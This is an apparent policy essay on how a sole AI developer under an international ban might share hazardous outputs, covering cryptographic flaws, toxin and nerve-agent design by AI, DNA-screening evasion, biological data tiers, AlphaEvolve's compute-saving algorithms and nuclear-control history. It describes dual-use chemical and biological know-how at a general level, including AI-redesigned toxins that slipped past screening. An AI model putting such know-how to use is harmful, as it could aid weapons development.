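A successful ban on other advanced AI would make this worse. Two companies have separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third may well do so soon. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States could find them too. Anyone who keeps such a finding secret today has to expect rivals to catch up. If only one laboratory had a sufficiently powerful model, it could keep a weakness secret for many years and would be more tempted to use it.

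### Software flaws and Project Glasswing

One compromise is to give everyone the repair but withhold the method of attack, as software companies already do. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the program's maintainer, who fixes it and sends users an update. The researcher publishes the details later, often after 90 days.

Anthropic used this approach on a large scale in April 2026. It kept its model Claude Mythos Preview off the market because the model could find and exploit flaws in much important software without human help. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model, along with about 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Maintainers outside the programme could still receive reports of individual flaws.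 OpenAI took a similar step in September by initially limiting the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The repairs spread much further than the model does. An iPhone user in Nairobi benefits when Apple finds and corrects a flaw, although no Kenyan agency has used Mythos. Equal sharing works quite well here because the maintainer can correct the program once for everybody.

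Sharing corrections works less well for software that only one country uses. All 11 launch partners were based in the United States, and none of them maintains Kenya's tax system. To protect that system, Kenya would have to use Mythos or show the code to Anthropic, which would then know the system's flaws before Kenya did. European Union officials spent weeks after the launch trying to get access to Mythos, while Britain's AI Security Institute tested it almost immediately. Corrections to American software were evidently not enough for these governments.

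Telling a maintainer about a flaw can also mean telling its government. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the authorities within two days. In 2018, the US government complained of being left out after Intel had reportedly warned several customers, including Chinese companies, about serious flaws in its processors. American officials learned of the flaws from the news.

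That case also showed that a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Intel and its partners had planned to announce the problem on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and began to work out why. The companies had to announce it six days early.

### Repairing cryptography without revealing the weakness

In their December warnings, the NSA and the companies tried to share the repair first, telling everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography while withholding the attack. Outsiders immediately began to guess what the attack was. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA wanted operators to remove and inferred that the weakness probably affects 256-bit elliptic curves, which are in common use. The companies have not confirmed this. A rival that knows which algorithm to examine is still far from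 knowing how to break it, but could save a lot of effort.

The strategy was possible only because replacement algorithms already existed. NIST had invited proposals for post-quantum algorithms in 2016 to prepare for quantum computers, and cryptographers from many countries spent years attacking each other's designs. If the AI models had broken an algorithm that had no replacement, people would have been warned to stop using something they still needed.

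Switching is also slow. No single maintainer can update every bank, passport and car, and both ends of a connection have to support the new algorithm. According to Whitehouse, about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and people who use reputable services and update their devices will get it automatically. Older systems are harder to switch. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to flaws that AI can find. Poorer countries will often have older equipment and fewer people to replace it. If the best-prepared members finish in 2027 and the slowest in 2035, anyone who knows the attack has eight years to use it on the slowest. A fair scheme would have to help the slowest members pay for the switch.

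Even a complete switch protects only future messages. The NSA itself warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later. A state that recorded an embassy's traffic in 2026 could read it in 2040 if it learned the method then. Publishing the attack after everyone has switched would therefore favour the states with the largest archives, while keeping it secret would favour anyone who already knows it. (Forged signatures are a smaller problem, because systems can stop accepting the old kind.)

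Members would also have to trust the laboratory's advice. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had made a standard. Governments may therefore hesitate when American agencies tell them to change their cryptography without fully explaining why. The laboratory could at least prove that it had found a weakness. For some attacks, a member could create a new key and ask the laboratory to break it. The laboratory could also use a zero-knowledge proof, as Google researchers did in March 2026 to let others verify an improved quantum attack without learning how it worked.

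It is much harder to show that the replacement is safe. The best evidence for an algorithm's safety is that capable people have tried to break it and failed. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world is just choosing its new algorithms and could gain confidence in them. But under a monopoly, only the developer could test them with the most powerful model. If it reported finding no weakness, the members could not tell whether it was hiding one.

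The sole developer's best option is probably to tell all members on the same day which algorithms to replace and by when, and to let cryptographers from several states direct its code-breaking tests and see the results. Those cryptographers would learn about any weaknesses they found, so the developer would have to choose them carefully and restrict their contact with their home countries. It would also have to control who can ask its model about cryptography, because an employee could otherwise use the model to quickly rediscover an attack even if its description were locked away.

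## Toxic molecules and redesigned toxins

A design for a toxic molecule can't hurt anyone until someone makes the molecule, whereas anyone who learns how to break a cipher can use the method on any fast enough computer. This extra step gives some protection against dangerous outputs in chemistry and biology, but the amount varies with the output, and AI is reducing it.

### The 2022 experiment

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new drugs. A Swiss government laboratory that works on chemical and biological threats invited it to a conference in 2021 to discuss how people might misuse such methods. Ekins, who runs the company, writes in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that it had never considered such misuse before.

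The company's program, MegaSyn, invents molecules and normally gives lower scores to any that seem toxic. Fabio Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors set it to favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours on the company's own server, MegaSyn generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents, and other known chemical weapons, none of which were in the training data. Many of the other molecules were new, and the software predicted that some would be deadlier than VX. The experiment took little effort because it was so similar to the company's ordinary work. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, MegaSyn had already designed possible Alzheimer's drugs that act on the same enzyme as VX.

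The experiment showed that a drug-design program can generate known poisons by itself. Because nobody made any of the molecules, it did not test whether the new ones were toxic or could be produced. A drug-design modeller commenting on *dual use of artificial intelligence powered drug discovery*, a discussion page about the paper, doubted that many were more toxic than VX. He wrote that such programs are good at finding molecules similar to known ones, but much less reliable when they predict something stronger than anything in their data.

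von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agrees that the reversal was easy. He thinks any specialist could do it in a few hours with about $100 of cloud computing. But he sees a long way from the list to a weapon. No program of the time could reliably judge whether a molecule was practical to make, and a weapon needs other properties besides toxicity. The standard antidotes to nerve agents would also work against new ones of the same type. Above all, he saw no need for new agents when the old ones are lethal enough, a doubt that the chemist Derek Lowe shared in The Japan Times (2022). Von Csefalvay feared that regulation would slow medical research without stopping a determined state.

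The practical objections resemble those to a list of drug candidates, many of which nobody can make. However, a poison doesn't have to pass trials in patients, as a drug candidate does. Governments also watch for the known agents and their ingredients, so a substance on no control list could appeal to someone who wants to avoid attention. This weakens the argument that nobody needs new agents. Von Csefalvay concedes this, but thought that the models of 2022 couldn't help to find such a substance.

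### What has changed since 2022

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning these weapons, asked a group of scientists to study AI. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites the 2022 experiment as a sign that such models can reduce the expertise needed to identify dangerous molecules. It estimates that thousands of relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls.

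The report also describes progress on the steps whose difficulty the critics of 2022 relied on. AI tools now plan how to make a molecule, and some companies sell them without checking who the customer is. Automated laboratories run experiments that clients order remotely. If someone combined the two, a user could in principle obtain a complex molecule without handling chemicals, and inspectors who track purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of the activity. These laboratories are still found mainly in advanced research, and the report's discussion of misuse draws on published reviews rather than new tests. Getting from a list of toxic molecules to a weapon is probably easier than it was in 2022, but nobody has measured how much easier.

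The report suggests that the OPCW itself use AI to search for unknown threats. A list of possible poisons is useful to people who build detectors and develop antidotes, and a sole developer might want to send it only to them.

A sole developer would also remove one of the critics' main reasons not to worry, which was that the predictions were often wrong. With the best AI in the world, it would presumably produce a list with far fewer errors. Greater accuracy would make its outputs more useful to share, but it would also make the dangerous ones more likely to work.

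### Redesigned toxins and DNA orders

Scientists who want to make a protein usually order a piece of DNA that encodes it. DNA companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) calls this step a choke point, and the team, led by Microsoft researchers, tested whether AI could get around it. They used freely available software to redesign known toxins such as ricin so that the sequence changed but the protein might still work. Screening programs could not reliably recognise the new versions. The team then worked with four DNA companies to correct the programs, which greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work. *Science* published the study in October 2025.

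The work took place entirely on computers. Natalio Krasnogor, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, takes the risk seriously but said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that turning a sequence into enough working toxin requires expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the designs may be impossible to make in quantity.

The order of events resembles the handling of a software flaw. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the team worked in secret for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and published only after the companies had widely adopted the fixes. This was possible because a few companies could install the fixes for everybody, but no comparable update exists for a new nerve agent.

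### Who may see the study's data

The 2022 paper had reached the public in a much more improvised way. Ekins and his colleagues withheld details of their method, and the Swiss laboratory approved the text. The journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. Publication took five months, and the journal accidentally released the paper before telling the team. Ekins now asks whether they should have done the work at all, though it led to invitations from the White House and the OPCW and a call from the FBI.

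The Microsoft team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about how to release its work. Some wanted everything made public so that others could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The team settled on managed access and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

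IBBIS holds the data and code in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software itself. A researcher who wants more than the public paper gives her name, institution and purpose. If a committee of biosecurity experts approves her request, she signs an agreement that includes a duty of secrecy. Under the rules, IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen, and there is a process for passing it to another organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment so that the scheme doesn't depend on yearly funding.

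A sole developer could copy much of this, especially the plans for declassification and succession, which secret archives often lack. The division of power is less reassuring, because Microsoft produced the research and also chose the levels, the funding and IBBIS as the keeper, whose committee chooses the readers. Microsoft has no obvious reason to abuse this arrangement, but an international laboratory's host state might. IBBIS also handles material from only one study, whereas a sole developer would produce new results every day.

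Case-by-case review is slow even when there are few requests. Biohub, a research organisation that offers biological AI models online, warns in its *Request for Research Access* that permission to work with restricted sequences can take up to 30 days.

### Biological data by level of hazard

A faster method is to sort data by type, so that most of it needs no review. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels because they worry that data can train AI models to design more dangerous viruses. Some evidence supports this. Two biological models whose developers left out certain viral data performed worse on tasks about viruses, and one of them improved when some of the same researchers gave it the missing kind of data.

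- Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and would stay open.
- Level 1 covers genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Users would need managed access, with a record of who took what.
- Level 2 covers data on traits such as which species a virus can infect, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals. Users would have to prove their identity.
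- Level 3 covers data on how viruses spread between people, cause disease or escape immunity. Each use would need approval.
- Level 4 covers changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones. It would have the strictest checks.

At the top two levels, researchers would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and would get back only results that someone had checked. OpenSAFELY already handles English health records this way, making it a small working example of output-only sharing, with the important difference that the researchers choose the questions.

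Level 1 includes predicted structures as well as measured ones. The proposal would therefore restrict data like the viral predictions that outside laboratories gave to the AlphaFold database, but only if the data were newly created. An output that seems harmless to a biologist looking at one protein may worry someone training a model on all of them.

More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on such data, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) stresses that the proposers want most biological data to stay open. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) had warned that restricting large amounts of data would hinder research and be impractical. Neither the proposers nor the Academies favour broad restrictions, but it is still unclear whether narrow ones would work. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, says that nobody has yet resolved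 whether controls on human pathogens would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict how well viruses reproduce from sequences alone. If models can learn the dangerous traits from level 1 data, restricting levels 3 and 4 won't achieve much.

The other difficulty is speed. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia scientist who likes the proposal asks how it would have worked in early 2020. The proposal exempts pathogens that are causing a significant outbreak. But when scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, China had reported only one death. Moderna settled the sequence of its vaccine two days later. A board that spent 30 days deciding whether the outbreak was significant would have delayed that step by a month.

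### What written help adds to practical skill

Many arguments about dangerous outputs assume that a person with good instructions can follow them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory on tasks such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

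Only four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The chatbots seemed to help with parts of the work. The chatbot group got further in nearly every step the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though that difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues estimate that, across all the tasks, the chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

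With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a novice outside the trial would have to find.

The result is partly reassuring for output-only sharing, because these novices could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked, and a fixed document allows none. But the chatbots often gave them wrong sequences and materials, and a sole developer's instructions would more likely be right. The novices are also the wrong comparison for a treaty between states. A state has trained biologists who may lack only one design, and they would gain much more from it than a student would. The same absorptive capacity that lets a state turn a shared output into a medicine also lets it turn one into a weapon.

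### Four outputs and what makes them hazardous

These cases suggest four questions to ask about a biological or chemical output. How much of the information needed to cause harm does it provide? A list of molecules, for example, leaves out how to make them. How much skill and equipment does the recipient still need? Is there a defence, such as an antidote or an updated screening program? Could harmless items add up to something harmful? *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for vetting users of biological AI, similarly argues that checking identities at the start can't detect someone who misuses a tool gradually.

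| Output | As a recipe for harm | Skill and equipment still needed | Defence | In combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine design | Usually describes one harmless part of a virus | A great deal | The vaccine itself | Designs against many imagined variants could reveal which changes escape immunity |
| Structure of a virus protein | A shape without instructions | A great deal | Sometimes a drug or vaccine | Large collections can train models |
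| Toxicity dataset | Names poisons but not how to make them | A chemistry laboratory | Antidotes for some types | Can steer a drug-design program towards poisons |
| Synthesis route | Nearly complete if the product is toxic | A trained chemist, perhaps less with automation | Controls on known ingredients, some antidotes | Steps from harmless routes may fit into a harmful one |

A vaccine against a virus that is already spreading should be released immediately. A vaccine against a variant that doesn't exist yet is a harder case, because its design may describe the changes that would produce the variant. Bloomfield and colleagues would put data about such changes at level 4. Restricting these designs would be unfortunate, since preparing for future pandemics is one of the most valuable things the laboratory could do. The developer could keep the designs ready and release each one when its variant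 appears, if members trust it to do so quickly.

A single virus structure is a good candidate for open release, and a collection of a million for managed access. Toxicity data are harder to classify because drug companies need them to avoid harming patients. An American government programme has already tested over 13,000 compounds and made the results public, so keeping similar data secret would protect little. For a much more accurate dataset, the developer could let companies submit a molecule and be warned if it looks toxic. This would help them make safer drugs without giving them the whole dataset, but they would have to reveal their molecules.

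Whether to release a synthesis route depends almost entirely on what it produces. A standing release should include a cheap way to make a malaria drug, which could be worth more to a poor country than the drug's structure, but no release should include a way to make a nerve agent. The Bucy report's rule of guarding know-how would block both, including one of the most useful things the laboratory could give poor members.

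### Reviewing millions of outputs

DeepMind's AlphaFold Server has made about 5 million predictions a year. If a sole developer produced that many biological results and an expert spent half an hour on each, the developer would need over 1,500 full-time reviewers. It would almost certainly use software to pick out the suspicious results.

Suppose that one result in 10,000 is dangerous, or 500 a year, and that the software catches 95% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless results. Reviewers would then have about 50,000 results to examine each year, which would take 16 people. Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged results would be dangerous, so reviewers would spend nearly all their time clearing harmless work and might stop paying attention. Another 25 dangerous results would go out unreviewed each year. The numbers are invented, but they show that the workload is manageable and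 the errors are not negligible. Sorting results by type would help, since a wheat protein needs less scrutiny than a human virus.

The software would also have to consider what each recipient already has. The developer can keep a record of this with managed access, but not with a standing release, because anyone can download the results and combine them. For a standing release, it would therefore have to judge each addition against everything it had already published.

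A result blocked by mistake can still be released later, though patients may die in the meantime, but a result released by mistake can't be recalled. If blocking a result would cause 1,000 deaths by slowing research, and releasing it might help start a pandemic that kills 10 million, the expected deaths are equal when the chance of that pandemic is one in 10,000. Few experts could tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, yet the first would strongly favour blocking and the second would favour release. Often the best answer is to delay release until there is a defence, as the Microsoft team did.

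Reviewers would probably block too much, because the public would hear about an attack that a released result led to but not about patients whom a blocked result could have saved. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from the American engineering biology consortium EBRC, recommends restrictions in proportion to the risk because the same tools matter for vaccines, farming and precision medicine. A monopoly makes overblocking worse, since a scientist who can't get a result from the only advanced laboratory may be unable to get it elsewhere.

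Neither the developer nor its host state, which would see even the blocked results, should therefore make the final decision alone. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear written rules, a neutral arbiter, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. Scientists complain that the US National Institutes of Health can take months over requests for genetic data and that its refusals are hard to challenge. In a treaty, the members could agree on the rules, the laboratory's staff could apply them, and a small panel from several states could hear appeals. Panel members would have to see the dangerous results, so they would need the same restrictions as the cryptographers who test the laboratory's code-breaking.

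A vetting committee that judges applicants by their institution will find it easier to approve someone from Oxford than someone from a new university in Malawi, so member countries should be able to vouch for their own scientists and answer for them if they misuse a result. If a deadline passes without a decision, low-hazard results should be released automatically, and the panel should take over the remaining decisions.

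## Algorithms and chip designs that help to build AI

Some outputs help people build AI systems, which is a different risk from that of a toxin design that can kill people. If the sole developer published a cheaper way to train models, every state that read it would come closer to the capability that the ban reserves for one laboratory, even a state that only wanted better translation software.

The best-documented source of such algorithms and chip designs is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It has improved warehouse routes as well as AI chips, and results that help to build AI can be hard to separate from those that don't.

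### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by trial and error. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores any version of the first. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program that scored well from its database, plus a few others for ideas.
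2. It gives them and their scores to a language model, Google's Gemini, which proposes a change to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the best programs become starting points for later rounds.

Many of Gemini's proposals fail, but this matters little because the evaluator catches them. The main limitation is that AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator, so it can't work on problems where somebody has to do an experiment by hand to judge each attempt. Much of AI development doesn't require such experiments. A computer can quickly time a piece of training code, whereas a drug takes years to test, so this method probably speeds up AI development more than medicine.

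### What it improved at Google

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, in 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. AI models spend most of their computation on multiplying matrices, but the new method has probably sped up very little training. It uses only 2% fewer multiplications than Strassen's each time a program applies it, and engineers design AI chips for the school method.

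Other results went straight into use at Google:

- A formula for assigning jobs to machines in data centres recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power on average. It favours machines whose free processor time and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs, so that less of either goes to waste.
- A chip multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing the size of the tiles made this step 23% faster than the experts' rule did, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
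- New low-level code made attention, a central calculation in most language models, 32% faster for one heavily used model.
- A change to an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU, removed some unnecessary bits. Ordinary design software caught the same saving independently at a later stage.

These gains are small by the standards of the field, and the danger comes from many of them adding up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, or about 1% every three days.

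Such products would also be hard for a reviewer to spot. The scheduling formula is only seven lines of code, and a reviewer couldn't tell from reading it how much it is worth to Google. But AlphaEvolve fitted it to Google's own mix of jobs and machines, so another company would probably gain less from it.

### AI's contribution to AI research in 2026

By 2026, AlphaEvolve was a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the tool's first year, also reports that it found better rules for managing cached data in two days, work that had previously taken people months. Google put AlphaEvolve on general sale in July. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models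 after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks.

AI also contributes to the research more generally. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When it included other developers' models, the rate was only 1.4 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

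METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic sells almost anyone access to its models but guards its research findings closely, evidently because it thinks a rival could gain more from the findings than from using the models.

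### Successive halvings of the computation

A limit on computing power works only while a given number of operations keeps producing roughly the same ability. Suppose a company wants to train a model that takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations with today's methods. This is twice the limit of 10²⁴ in both the consortium proposal and the MIRI draft, so the company can't train it. If the sole developer then publishes a method that halves the computation, the company can train the same model with 10²⁴ operations, which the limit allows.

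The table repeats this for further halvings. The last column assumes that the computation needed keeps falling threefold a year.

| Halvings | A run of 10²⁴ operations now matches one that used to take | Limit that would be as strict as the original | Time at the historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| 3 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.9 years |
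| 5 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²² | 3.2 years |
| 7 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²¹ | 4.4 years |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 9.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.3 years |

After two halvings, a permitted run could match the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1. After seven, the limit would have to fall below 10²² operations to keep banning the same models, and the MIRI draft requires no approval or monitoring below that level. Anyone could then legally train a model that the treaty had originally banned for everyone. If AI doubled the speed of this progress, that would happen after about 2.2 years instead of 4.4.

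Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, or nearly three halvings. The treaty's inspectors would have little warning of another publication like that.

AlphaEvolve's improvements to Google's data centres and chips let the same machines do more operations, but they would not loosen the limit in this way, because a model still needs as many operations as before. Such gains weaken a different safeguard. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and would take roughly five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is too slow to be much of a threat. If the number of operations needed halved three times, the same chips could produce an equally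 capable model in about seven and a half months, and faster code would shorten that further.

The table may exaggerate the danger. Two methods that each halve the computation may remove some of the same waste, so together they may save less than three quarters of it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also raises the possibility that much progress depends on methods that emerge only at new, larger scales of training. If so, a method that halves the computation for the sole developer's largest run might do little for a run below the limit.

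### How the two proposals restrict AI research

Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit on the computing power used in training as algorithms improve. In principle, this would let the consortium publish even a very efficient method. If a method halved the computing power needed to train a model, the limit would fall by half too. A company that had been training at the limit could then build the same model with half the computing power, but nobody could build a stronger one. The authorities would have to find smaller and smaller training runs, though, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that the limit may become unworkable once advanced models are small and cheap enough.

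The proposal also calls for vetting research. This would be awkward for a laboratory whose purpose is safety, because the methods it held back might include the safer designs it most wants other developers to adopt. To stop scientists from passing on what they know, the proposal would have them sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison and bar them from working on similar projects after they leave the consortium.

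The MIRI draft goes further and restricts research everywhere. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative, since limiting only training would let AI improve through better algorithms. If that continued long enough, home computers would become dangerous, and they don't think governments should monitor those. The draft would forbid research that advances general AI or makes the treaty harder to verify, but would allow work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

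Enforcement would focus on the people with the skills for this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them, so states could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research, so a sole developer couldn't release a new one until the treaty body had approved it for everybody.

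That approval step seems worth copying because it gives someone other than the laboratory a chance to object. But the reviewers would need to understand the method, and could then use it themselves.

### Five borderline outputs

It is more useful to ask whether an output reduces the computation needed for a general model, or makes AI chips easier to produce or hide, than whether it helps AI at all, because electricity and good schools also help AI. For example, Google Cloud describes how AlphaEvolve sped up two algorithms that had slowed the training of chemistry models at the American company Schrödinger. One lists which atoms are close together, and the other adds up long-range forces between them. Training became about four times as fast, but language models don't need to track atoms, so the sole developer could publish both algorithms.

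A general optimisation method is much riskier. It searches for the best values of many variables at once, and training a language model means doing this for billions of variables. To check whether the method helps, the developer could train a small language model with and without it, although this test might miss a gain that appears only in larger models. If the method did help, the developer could still use it to plan a country's bus timetable and release only the timetable.

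The developer should release a better battery. It would help AI slightly, because data centres keep batteries for backup power, but it would help cars and power grids far more and wouldn't let anyone train a stronger model under the limit.

A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions for a chip. A compiler improvement that works only on laptop processors is fairly safe to release, while one for AI chips would have the same effect as AlphaEvolve's faster attention code. The developer could install improvements for AI chips on monitored computing clusters without publishing them. Unfortunately, many ideas in compiler design work on both types of chip.

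A new chip-making material, such as a better light-sensitive coating for printing circuits, would improve the chips in cars and hospital scanners as well as AI chips. Few factories can make advanced chips, and the treaty would track their AI chips anyway, so the developer could supply the coating to factories under inspection. But it should withhold any material that would let a country make advanced chips without the specialised machines it now has to import.

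The risk of sharing a large set of worked solutions depends mostly on how many there are and how detailed they are. A few hundred solved problems are about as much as a textbook contains, but millions with full reasoning could be used for distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. To reduce this risk, the developer could publish finished proofs without the model's working.

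### The cost to industry, and whether others would find the results anyway

Withholding everything that might speed up AI would deprive ordinary industry of many benefits. Google's AlphaEvolve shortened warehouse routes at FM Logistic by 10.4% and made software from JetBrains, which sells tools for programmers, over 15% faster. It also cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30% for the sequencing company PacBio. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius describe 16 customers, and at least six used AlphaEvolve for chip design, chip-making, code for graphics processors, or training and running AI models. Google chose these examples to advertise the product, so the share among all customers could be quite different, but industrial uses that might also speed up AI are clearly not rare.

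Most of the programs that these customers received solve one company's problem and would be safe to hand over. It would be harder to decide which requests to accept. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve to write code for the graphics processors of a supercomputer that runs scientific simulations. Much scientific code multiplies matrices, as AI training does, so a company could ask for faster simulation code and train a model with it. Google's customers run the evaluator on their own machines, but a sole developer would need to inspect it, and even then might not be able to tell what the customer would use the code for.

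The consortium paper mentions a "compute bank", a central cluster that members could use remotely while the consortium monitored what they ran. The developer could build its secret training methods into that cluster. A hospital could then train a cheap model for reading scans and download it without learning the methods. Members would get much of the methods' benefit for narrow AI, though they would depend on the developer for every training run.

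The usual objection to withholding algorithms is that others would find them anyway. The evidence supports this as long as research is unrestricted. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems, and reports good results with models that anyone can download.

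These imitators had advantages that a secretive monopoly would not give outsiders. DeepMind had described its method in detail and published the scores they needed to beat. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve works better with a stronger language model, and under a ban only the sole developer would have the strongest models. If Davidson's concern about scale is right, outsiders below the limit might never find some of the methods.

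The strength of the objection therefore depends on the treaty. The consortium proposal mainly restricts large training runs, so universities could continue to invent algorithms on small computers, and a result that the laboratory withheld might stay secret for only a year or two. The MIRI draft would forbid most of that research, so a secret could last much longer, but the gap between the laboratory and its members would keep growing. If the laboratory alone continued to make threefold gains each year, after five years it could train a given model with 1/243 of the computation that a member would need. Members would have good reason to worry about who controlled the laboratory.

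The developer should at least review its withheld results every year and release any that outsiders have already published. Keeping those secret would hurt industry without protecting the ban.

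## Radioisotopes and nuclear fuel supplied without the technology

Governments have supplied nuclear products since the 1940s while trying to limit who could make them. No other product has been shared this way for as long. Nuclear fuel is also dual-use, since the machines that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it for a bomb.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report and denatured fuel

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government wanted to prevent an arms race without giving up the peaceful uses of atomic energy. A committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, had a board of consultants under David Lilienthal draw up a plan. The resulting *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed something very close to a sole developer. An international authority would have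 a monopoly on mining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium and studying atomic explosives, while nations and companies could do other work on atomic energy.

The consultants had concluded that inspection alone would fail. A reactor that makes plutonium looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to judge the owner's intentions. If only the authority may run such reactors, anyone else who builds one has broken the agreement, whatever they plan to do with it. The consortium proposal's ban on large training runs relies on the same logic. The consultants also wanted the authority to do its own research, because an authority that only enforced the rules would soon know too little to recognise new dangers.

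The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that only a system of control built around the benefits of atomic energy could succeed. It described radioactive tracers for medicine and science as the most clearly safe use, needing no limits. The safety of power stations was less certain because they use a lot of fuel, but nations could run them under light supervision if the fuel was "denatured", or made hard to use in weapons. The proposed international authority would generate about half of all atomic power as a by-product of making this fuel, and others could generate the rest.

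Denaturing depends on isotopes, forms of an element that behave alike chemically but differ slightly in weight. Bombs need uranium-235 or plutonium. If the authority mixed in enough of another isotope of the same element, the material would still fuel a reactor but would not readily explode. No ordinary chemical process could separate the isotopes, so a country would have to sort the atoms by weight in huge plants like those at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The consultants estimated that a state that seized one power reactor's fuel might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

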